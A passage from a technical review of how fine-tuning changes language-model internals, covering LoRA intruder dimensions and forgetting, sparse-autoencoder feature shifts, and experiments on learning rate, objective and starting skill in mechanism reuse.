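W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the i-th piece, and the singular vectors vᵢ and uᵢ are its input and output directions. The singular vectors all have length 1, and the u's are at right angles to one another, as are the v's. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first few can affect the output most.

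Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε

where the xᵢ are the base matrix's singular vectors and ε is a threshold such as 0.5. They apply the test to the output directions, the u's, and usually only to the ten with the largest singular values.

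A small example shows how an intruder emerges. We start with a 100 × 100 matrix that has 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are those numbers, and each singular vector points along one coordinate axis. We then add a rank-one update θvvᵀ, which has the same form as an update that writes a single fact into an MLP layer. The vector v has 0.1 in every coordinate, so it has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with each old singular vector. The table shows how the top singular vector changes as the strength θ grows.

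| Strength of the update | Top singular value | Cosine with the closest old vector | Cosine with the update's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

At a strength of 0.2, the top vector is still mostly an old one, tilted towards the update. At 0.3, it counts as an intruder if the threshold is 0.5, although its singular value is barely above the old maximum. At 1, it nearly matches the update's direction. The other 99 vectors shift too, but each keeps a cosine above 0.6 with some old vector.

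The 100 old vectors span the whole space, so the new top vector is a mixture of them. In n dimensions, a vector can have a cosine as low as 1/√n with every vector in such a set, which is 1/64 for n = 4,096. An intruder in a matrix like this one is therefore a new combination of directions that the matrix could already produce, now with a much larger weight.

### Which fine-tuned models have intruders

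Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, such as judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, and all versions reached similar accuracy. They also examined models that others had fine-tuned, LLaMA-7B on instructions and LLaMA2-7B on code or mathematics.

RoBERTa consistently had intruders among the ten strongest vectors in each matrix at ranks up to 16, and LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to at least 256. LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, where more vectors qualify as intruders.

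The number of intruders depends on the update's scaling as well as its rank. LoRA multiplies its update BA by α/r, where r is the rank and the developer chooses α. High-rank versions of RoBERTa had few or no intruders when α was set to 2r. When α was fixed at 8, versions of every rank had intruders, although accuracy on the tasks stayed about the same.

Intruders develop gradually during training. In one matrix that the researchers followed, an intruder's singular value rose, which moved it up the ranking, while its direction kept changing. Larger training sets produced more intruders at rank 8, up to a point, but not at rank 1. The random starting values made almost no difference.

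LoRA's update is the product of two trained matrices, B and A. This seems to be part of the cause, because multiplying them exaggerates the difference between strong and weak directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed A at random values with equal singular values and trained only B, the number of high-ranking intruder dimensions fell sharply.

The contrast with full fine-tuning has exceptions. For LLaMA2-7B trained on code, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders when the researchers counted all singular vectors, not just the top ten. They suggest that full fine-tuning has to change more because code is further from the pretraining text. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer exception in ViT-Base, an image classifier. Full fine-tuning on either of two image sets produced some of the highest intruder counts of the methods compared.

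### Forgetting and the effect of shrinking an intruder

Intruders damage what the model learned in pretraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured this forgetting mainly by the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

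Both quantities could grow simply because longer or stronger training changes the weights more. So the researchers rescaled the strongest intruder in each matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W₀ is the base matrix, ΔW is the fine-tuning update, and σuvᵀ is the intruder component. Setting λ to 1 leaves the fine-tuned matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the component. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the new task and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

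| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −1.9 | −23.1 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
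| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |

Shrinking the intruders by 30% usually barely reduced accuracy and undid between a ninth and a third of the forgetting. Shrinking an old direction of similar strength in RoBERTa increased forgetting and hurt accuracy more. This is good causal evidence that the intruders' strength harms older abilities.

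Intruders cannot be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA in most of the single-task comparisons without having intruders. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, most of all at low ranks. Each task also added its own intruders. They attribute the losses to this build-up, but they did not shrink the intruders in this experiment, so the evidence here is only a correlation.

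### How strong an update has to be

In the 100 × 100 example, an intruder appeared at a strength of about 0.3, though the largest old singular value was 1. Shuttleworth and colleagues had explained intruders with a random update stronger than the largest old value, which is sufficient but more than the update needs. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a lower threshold from the theory of how large matrices respond to an added direction:

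s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)), with θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

D(z) = φ(z) [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

The σᵢ are the base matrix's p singular values, c is its shorter side divided by its longer one, and z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. The result, θ̄, is the critical strength for a single added direction. The denominator, γσ₁(BA), is the strength of the strongest direction in the LoRA update, with γ = α/r. A developer would have to multiply the update by s* for an intruder to appear. If θ̄ is 0.34 and γσ₁(BA) is 0.17, s* is 2. If s* is below 1, the trained model should already have an intruder in that matrix.

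For a square matrix, c is 1 and θ̄ is 1/φ(z₀). In the example, with z₀ = 1.01, this gives 0.34, close to the strength at which the top vector failed the cosine test. But the formula works poorly on this small example because the singular value nearest z₀ dominates the sum. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value raises θ̄ from 0.02 to 0.46. Xie and Alanwar checked for this problem in the five ordinary language models they used, and the same move typically changed the threshold by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.4.

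They then tested the formula on 18 LoRA updates for seven base models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and two with quite different designs. In 9,840 scans of individual matrices, they multiplied the update by a range of strengths and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two of the recorded strength in 82% of the scans.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the update's median threshold for every matrix in it scores 83%, though this requires having already done the scans. The simpler rule based on the largest old singular value scores 71%, but it ranks the matrices slightly better than the main version of the formula (correlation 0.72 against 0.66).

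Better evidence comes from predicting which matrices already have intruders at the strength used in training. Given a random matrix with an intruder and a random one without, the formula ranks them correctly 89% of the time. A version that averages two ways of choosing z₀ was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this version after seeing their own results, but it did as well on six updates that other people trained.

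The formula assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to the old singular vectors. Trained updates created intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicted. Xie and Alanwar attribute most of the difference to the update's actual position relative to the old vectors and to the update having several directions, any of which can cross the threshold first.

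Forgetting also began near the threshold. Across 16 updates, the strength at which the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold. When the researchers strengthened only the Mistral matrices predicted to be above their thresholds, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An equally large change to the matrices below their thresholds raised it to only 39. In Qwen and Llama, the same comparison gave a difference of a factor of about 1.5, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

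### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

A rank-16 LoRA update changes a matrix along at most 16 directions. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, the change to each matrix was spread over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Excluding the part along the matrix's leading original directions, the strongest direction of the change had a median strength of 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. All 420 matrices stayed below the threshold.

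They attribute the difference between the two methods to this spreading, but a rough calculation suggests that it is only part of the explanation. The total strength of an update spread over 385 directions is at most √385, or about 20, times that of its strongest direction. Even if Qwen's update were concentrated in one direction, it would reach at most about a tenth of the threshold. Unless much of the update lies along the leading old directions, which the measurement leaves out, full fine-tuning must also have changed the matrices less overall.

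### Whether a new direction is a new mechanism

An intruder would count as a newly built mechanism only if it implemented a new computation. The cosine test doesn't check for this, because it compares only the output directions of one matrix, not what activates them or which later components read them.

Full fine-tuning learns the same tasks without intruders, which is strong evidence that the tasks don't require them. On sentence entailment, RoBERTa reached 87.5% with full fine-tuning and between 86.8% and 87.4% with LoRA. The circuit study by Wang, Hu and colleagues also supports this, since LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the edges of arithmetic circuits in similar ways, but the study did not look for intruders.

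The number of intruders also depends on the base model more than one would expect if intruders implemented the learned skill. Xie and Alanwar trained several models on the same mathematics problems with the same LoRA settings at rank 256. Intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral's matrices and none of OLMo-2's. Their formula explains most of this difference using the singular values before fine-tuning and the strength of the update, with no information about what the model learned.

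The shrinking experiments show that an intruder can encode part of a new skill. RoBERTa lost 18.7% of its accuracy on sentence entailment when the researchers shrank the intruders of a rank-1 update to a tenth of their strength. At rank 1, LoRA adds only one direction to each matrix, so anything it learns in that matrix has to use that direction. At rank 8, the same shrinking reduced accuracy by 5.1%, because the other directions could encode more of the skill.

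It may be more useful to see an intruder as having both a wanted and an unwanted effect. It responds whenever any text produces its input direction vᵢ, much as a newly stored fact responds to overlapping keys. This response helps on the training task but adds the same output on other text, where the model doesn't need it. This would explain why reducing the intruder's strength helps old abilities so much more than it hurts the new one. In Mistral, Xie and Alanwar limited the strength of each matrix's update to keep it below the predicted threshold. This cut forgetting by 62%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems was at least as high as before. Lowering the strength of every update by the same factor worked about as well.

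An artificial experiment by Xie and Alanwar separates strength from novelty. They added updates of the same total size to about 24 Qwen matrices:

| Shape of the update | Position relative to the old singular vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Random | Intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| One direction | Along the strongest old vectors | No intruder at any strength |
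| One direction | Along the weaker old vectors | New leading singular value, but no intruder |
| Spread over 16 directions | Random | Intruder, but at three times the strength |
| Spread over many directions | Along the strongest old vectors | No intruder at any strength |

The third case matters most for the question of mechanisms. Fine-tuning can make a direction that was weak in the base model the strongest in the matrix. The test does not count this direction as an intruder because it already existed, but strengthening it could change what the component does far more than adding a weak intruder would. The opposite error is also possible, because an intruder may only combine old outputs that already occurred together.

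Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to the test itself. Reordering a network's hidden units can leave its behaviour exactly the same and still change the cosines. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and has little reason to reorder units, so this may rarely matter in practice. Their alternative asks whether a new direction lies outside the space spanned by the leading old ones:

‖P₀u‖² < ε

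where P₀ keeps only the part of u inside that space. The two definitions can disagree completely. In the 100 × 100 example, suppose the leading old directions are those that hold 99% of the squared singular values. At a strength of 1, about 91% of the new top vector's squared length lies inside their space. It is clearly an intruder by the cosine test and clearly not one by the other.

Wang, Gu and Huang also built a fine-tuning method that cannot create new output directions. It keeps the weights frozen and learns only how much to scale each number in a layer's input. On image, language-understanding and text-generation tasks, it performed about as well as LoRA and caused less forgetting. This supports the view that many fine-tuning tasks only require using existing output directions differently, though none of these tasks was chosen because the base model lacked the skill.

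The link between intruders and a model's quality also weakens outside the original setting. Cadenhead and colleagues compared intruder counts with the generalisation gap, which is the loss on unseen examples of the new task minus the loss on the training examples. Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa had some of the fewest intruders and the largest gap on a grammar task, while fully fine-tuned ViT-Base had some of the most intruders and the smallest gap on one image set. These findings are compatible with the forgetting results, because the generalisation gap measures performance on the new task rather than the loss of old abilities. But they mean the number of intruders is a poor general measure of what fine-tuning did.

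### Similar activations with different features

A fully fine-tuned model with no intruders may still have changed considerably in ways that its weight matrices don't show. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for such changes in the model's internal vectors, or activations. He fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned, one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 separately on each of four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth.

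He then ran the model on other examples before and after training and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of residual stream vectors at three of its 26 layers. He also passed both sets through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model, and compared which features were active and how strongly. He kept the autoencoders frozen, so any difference had to come from the model. The table gives the similarities at the end of training, with the largest autoencoders.

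| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence entailment | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The two measures can differ this much because activations share a large common part. Suppose a vector changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine is 0.98. An autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before it computes features. If the offset is (10, 0), the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and could activate two different features. A high cosine between activations is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left a model's representations unchanged.

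Low similarity between features is also weak evidence of new ones. A feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift can turn many borderline features on or off without much effect on the output. Chopra did not compare the drop in similarity with the effect of random changes of the same size, or test whether the changed features affect the fine-tuned model's answers. A frozen autoencoder also has no feature for something that only the fine-tuned model encodes, and would reconstruct it as a mixture of old features.

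To see which features changed, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, shifted the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. Many of these features had no obvious connection to the training task. At layer 22, features for program code made up 4 of the 10 affected after training on sentence entailment and 5 of the 20 affected after training on mathematics. These are small samples, and a language model assigned the labels from short descriptions.

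Chopra also concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because it affected 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These totals are hard to interpret because the method keeps the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the totals mainly reflect the number of directions. By the similarity measure, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than entailment or mathematics training did, and it changed layer 22 far more than layer 7.

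The names of individual features may also be unreliable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when another training run does not reproduce its features. Chopra's comparison used the same autoencoder before and after training, so this problem does not explain the falling similarity. But a different autoencoder might divide the same change into different features, with different names.

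## Experiments on learning rate, training length, objective and starting skill

Studies of arithmetic, backdoors and new languages differ in model, task and amount of training, so comparing them cannot show which condition determines whether fine-tuning reuses an old mechanism or builds a new one. A few experiments change one condition at a time and then inspect the model.

### Small models with known mechanisms

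In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied models whose skills they knew in advance. They made some of these models with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. One such program counts the a's in a string and attends only to them.

Other models, with six layers and about three million weights, learned their skills by training on strings of a's, b's and c's produced by a random grammar. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task, for example counting the a's in the last 40 positions. After 200,000 training steps, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to count only b's.

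The experiments varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and how often the models had to count b's during pretraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All these models could count a's perfectly before fine-tuning.

| Share of pretraining counts that asked for b's | Learning rate | b's before | b's after 1,000 steps | b's after 10,000 steps | a's after 10,000 steps |
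|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 27.1 | 28.5 | 51.8 | 29.0 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 39.8 | 99.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 27.1 | 99.4 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 92.6 |

When the model could already count b's, it had little to learn from fine-tuning and mostly kept its ability to count a's. When the model could not yet count b's, it learned to do so at a speed that depended on the learning rate, and it stopped giving the right count for a's. In one exception to this pattern, with b's in 30% of the pretraining counts and the highest learning rate, accuracy on a's fell to 14.7%.

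The mix of fine-tuning data mattered as much. Jain and colleagues added a shortcut to some strings by giving them exactly one more b than a, so that a model could count the a's and add one instead of counting the b's. When every fine-tuning string had the shortcut, models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned only the shortcut. At all three learning rates, they scored almost 100% on strings with the shortcut and at most 1.6% on strings without it.

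Longer training increased reliance on the shortcut, even in a model that could already do the task without it. A model that counted b's with 99.9% accuracy before fine-tuning still scored 99.6% on ordinary strings after 1,000 steps on shortcut data at the highest learning rate, but only 9.4% after 10,000 steps. If one training string in five lacked the shortcut, accuracy stayed above 99%.

### Finding the old skill under a wrapper

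A model that counts the a's and adds one has a wrapper. It outputs g(f(x)), where f is the old count and g the added step, so removing g should bring back f. To look for g, Jain and colleagues estimated how the loss on the old task would change if they set a weight w to zero:

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

If a weight is 2 and its gradient is 0.3, setting the weight to zero should lower the loss by about 0.6. The neurons with the largest estimated fall in loss were removed. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate on shortcut data, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's but damaged the counting of b's. In the compiled model, zeroing one weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 points.

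The researchers chose those neurons because removing them would help the old task, so some improvement was guaranteed. But deleting a handful of neurons cannot install a counting procedure, so this is stronger evidence than a probe that the fine-tuned model still had one. Linear probes gave the same result in most settings, reading the number of a's from the middle of the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. The exception was a higher learning rate combined with a model that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning.

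A further test retrained the models to count a's. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others within about 3,000. A control model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The advantage over the control is large for the first group but modest for the second, which may have lost some of the old mechanism.

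Even training a model to give the number of b's when asked for a's did not slow the revival much. In another version, three tokens all named the counting task. After fine-tuning with one of them, the model failed to count a's when given that token but counted them perfectly when given either of the others, provided pretraining had asked for b's often enough.

Jain and colleagues repeated the idea with 91-million-weight language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists. In the harshest version, 12% of the model's stories had a twist before this retraining and 56% after 30 steps. A control that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up on this measure, though not on the loss. The percentages fluctuate between checkpoints,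 and the twist classifier was 92% accurate.

### Settings in which the old skill changed

The compiled models give the clearest cases of real change. At a learning rate of 0.001, the counter never learned to attend to b's. At 0.01 it attended to b's but still attended to a's, and retraining at a tiny learning rate brought the old skill back. At 0.1 it counted b's perfectly, but its old attention pattern was distorted and the same retraining did not restore it. When every string contained the shortcut, however, the model kept attending to a's even at 0.1.

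Another compiled program sorts the letters of a string in its first layer and reads off the fifth largest in its last. The model was then fine-tuned to output a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it kept the sorting step, changed the reading step and reached 91% accuracy. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was only 29% and 53%. At 0.1, accuracy reached 99% even though the sorting step was damaged, which suggests the model learned another way to pick the letter.

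So a low learning rate favours redirecting an old step that is useful, while training at a high rate can replace the step altogether. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because the compiled models used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

### From addition to a new operation

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with the same algorithm can differ in how easily they learn the next one, so starting skill depends on more than whether a network has a mechanism. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31, in which 20 + 15 gives 4. All of them used the dial method seen in GPT-2-XL, which stores numbers as angles.

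Ordinary training concentrated this work in part of the first layer. Sager and colleagues also trained networks in which every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, and there the work spread over nearly all of them. They measured the spread with

effective neurons = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If two of four neurons have size 1 and the others 0, the result is 4/2 = 2. The concentrated networks had about 154 effective neurons and the distributed ones about 254.

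They then fine-tuned both kinds on a new operation and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the network got 90% of unseen problems right.

| New operation | From a concentrated circuit | From a distributed circuit | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently. Knowing addition more than halved the time concentrated networks took to learn subtraction, but made no difference for distributed ones. The ranking by training time stayed the same at a third and at three times the fine-tuning learning rate. Most of the difference came from spare capacity in the concentrated networks. Removing their nearly unused neurons left accuracy on addition unchanged but increased the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs.

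On other targets, the effect of pretraining depended heavily on how well the old features matched the new task. Both kinds of network learned (a + b + 7) mod 31, which needs only a new final step, 2.3 to 6.6 times faster after pretraining than from random weights. Pretraining slowed both kinds down on multiplication, which doesn't use the same angles as addition.

### Supervised examples or reward

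Comparing training objectives is harder, because changing the objective usually changes the data and the amount learned too. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised examples and then further with a variant of GRPO. They looked for each model's circuit by learning a mask m for every attention head:

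head output = (1 − m) × output on the original prompt + m × output on a changed prompt

The changed prompt might swap the answer key or the molecule in a chemistry question. Training pushed the model towards the changed prompt's answer and penalised the number of heads switched, so the heads that remained switched are the ones that carry the answer.

The starting model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. After supervised training, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original circuit's heads. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68%. Among the runs that learned the new task best, supervised training had preserved 59.0% of the original circuit's heads after the second epoch, and reinforcement learning had preserved 72.5%. The two methods preserved similar shares when the models had learned little of the new task.

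Chance explains much of this overlap. A random set of 265 heads would contain 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 would contain 51%. The supervised model's overlap is barely above chance, which could mean that training reorganised the circuit or that the search picks different heads each time. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how much two searches on the same model overlap. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so some heads that had dropped out of the circuit must have returned. The search may be unstable, or reward training may have restored them.

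They acknowledge that the study covers one model, attention heads only and few tasks. Its results agree with Park's finding that GRPO added few lasting heads. But the reward-trained models sometimes learned less of the new task, and a model that learns less can be expected to change less.

### Retraining a language model to fill in blanks

Some developers change the objective more radically by turning an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts from a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several rounds, and each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models with the originals: Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with Llama-2-7B.

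They used the same edge scoring as Wang's arithmetic study and kept the top 1,000 edges for each model. They also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by score:

average layer = Σₗ l × Aₗ / Σₗ Aₗ

where Aₗ is the total score in layer l. If layer 4 has three quarters of the total and layer 20 has the rest, the average is 8. All the circuit measurements use problems that both models of a pair solved.

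| Task | Pair | Accuracy before → after | Edge overlap | Average layer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Qwen → Dream | 95.6 → 90.2 | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 97.2 → 87.6 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Giving a later year | Qwen → Dream | 96.2 → 91.8 | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 94.3 → 83.2 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number | Qwen → Dream | 23.6 → 47.7 | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
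| | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 25.3 → 32.2 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | Qwen → Dream | 63.2 → 75.3 | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 64.0 → 69.5 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In the third task, the model must combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, so its early choices depend on how the sum ends. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps old pathways when the text so far is enough to answer, and reorganises them when the answer depends on the whole sequence.

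The shift to earlier layers supports this better than the overlaps do. It appears in both pairs, with new samples of prompts and with 50 to 1,000 edges. The overlaps are less consistent, since in Dream the missing-phrase task has a higher overlap than the name task. All the overlaps are also below the 0.385 that Makou and colleagues found between two circuits from identical weights, although they used a different task and search method.

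Ablations add causal evidence. Disabling the edges that Qwen and Dream share on the name task cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On the target-number task, disabling the early-layer structures hurt the diffusion models much more than disabling random or late-layer structures.

The two kinds of task also differ in starting skill, which Kong and colleagues do not separate from the type of task. The original models solved over 94% of the name and year problems, but only about a quarter of the target-number problems and under two thirds of the missing-phrase problems. The mechanism changed most where starting skill was weakest and retraining improved it, a pattern that would fit Jain's results equally well. Kong and colleagues do caution that the objective, the training data and the way of generating text all changed together, so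 the results cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Predicting where the mechanism will be

If starting skill matters so much, it should be possible to forecast the result of fine-tuning. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try this for the location of the mechanism. They begin with a trial run on 1% of the data, for one epoch at 1% of the usual learning rate. It moves the weights by a small amount Δθ, and they extrapolate each component's causal effect E from there:

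E(after) ≈ E(before) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

S measures how quickly a component's effect changes as the weights change, and K is the number of small weight changes, or steps, left until the end of training. Suppose the effect is 0.1 and one step adds 0.002. If S stays constant, 100 steps bring it to 0.3. Nobody knows the right K in advance, so the method averages over ten values from a range that depends on the task.

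They tested the forecasts mainly by training only the highest-scoring 20% of Mistral-7B's weights. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new task.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3 | 15.7 |
| Random 20% | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| Most important in the base model | 87.5 | 55.8 |
| Most important after the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| Most important by forecast | 98.5 | 98.8 |

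Choosing components that matter in the base model worked no better than choosing at random for logic, and only slightly better for arithmetic. This counts against the view that fine-tuning strengthens whatever circuit a search finds beforehand. As the arithmetic grew harder, up to seven digits or six steps, choices based on the base model or a trial run got much worse, while the forecast held up.

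The comparison has a weakness. Training all the weights did worst, which suggests a poor recipe for full training. The gaps were smaller with LoRA, where accuracy was 71.8% with equal ranks everywhere and 100% with ranks set by the forecast. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the forecast identified the final mechanism. Chen and colleagues checked that more directly by comparing the top 50 components with those of a fully fine-tuned model, but mainly on the task of choosing the right name, which base models usually do well.

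A successful forecast implies that the starting weights and the task largely determine which components fine-tuning will recruit, but not that those components already performed the computation. A part of the network may be easy to train for multiplication even if it did no multiplication before, much as unused neurons made subtraction easier to learn in Sager's networks.

### From small models to large ones

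Of the four conditions, starting skill has the strongest evidence. Jain and colleagues changed only how often b's were the target in pretraining, and the effect of fine-tuning went from almost no change to a newly learned skill. They also varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the data mix separately, so the evidence for these is also causal in small models. Evidence from large models is limited. Park's comparison of training methods also changed the learning rate, and Sun did not examine the model's internals in the reinforcement learning study. The evidence on objectives is the weakest, because neither Rojas Nunez nor Kong changed the objective alone.

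These numbers will not apply to larger models. A learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in a network with three million weights is little help in choosing the rate for one with seven billion. Each of Jain's problems also began with a token naming the task, which makes it easy to put a wrapper over one task without changing the others. Jain and colleagues assume that a model pretrained on much of the web will rarely lack every skill relevant to a new task. If they are right, reuse should be more common in large models than in theirs, and a result like the one with 0.1% of b's should be rarer.

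Sager's spare neurons may not exist in large models, because they depend on the optimizer. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24% of the MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and a penalty on large weights added to the gradient. With AdamW, which applies the penalty separately and is the usual choice for language models, 0.9% were nearly unused. A large model trained with AdamW would have to learn a new computation mostly by changing neurons that already do something else.
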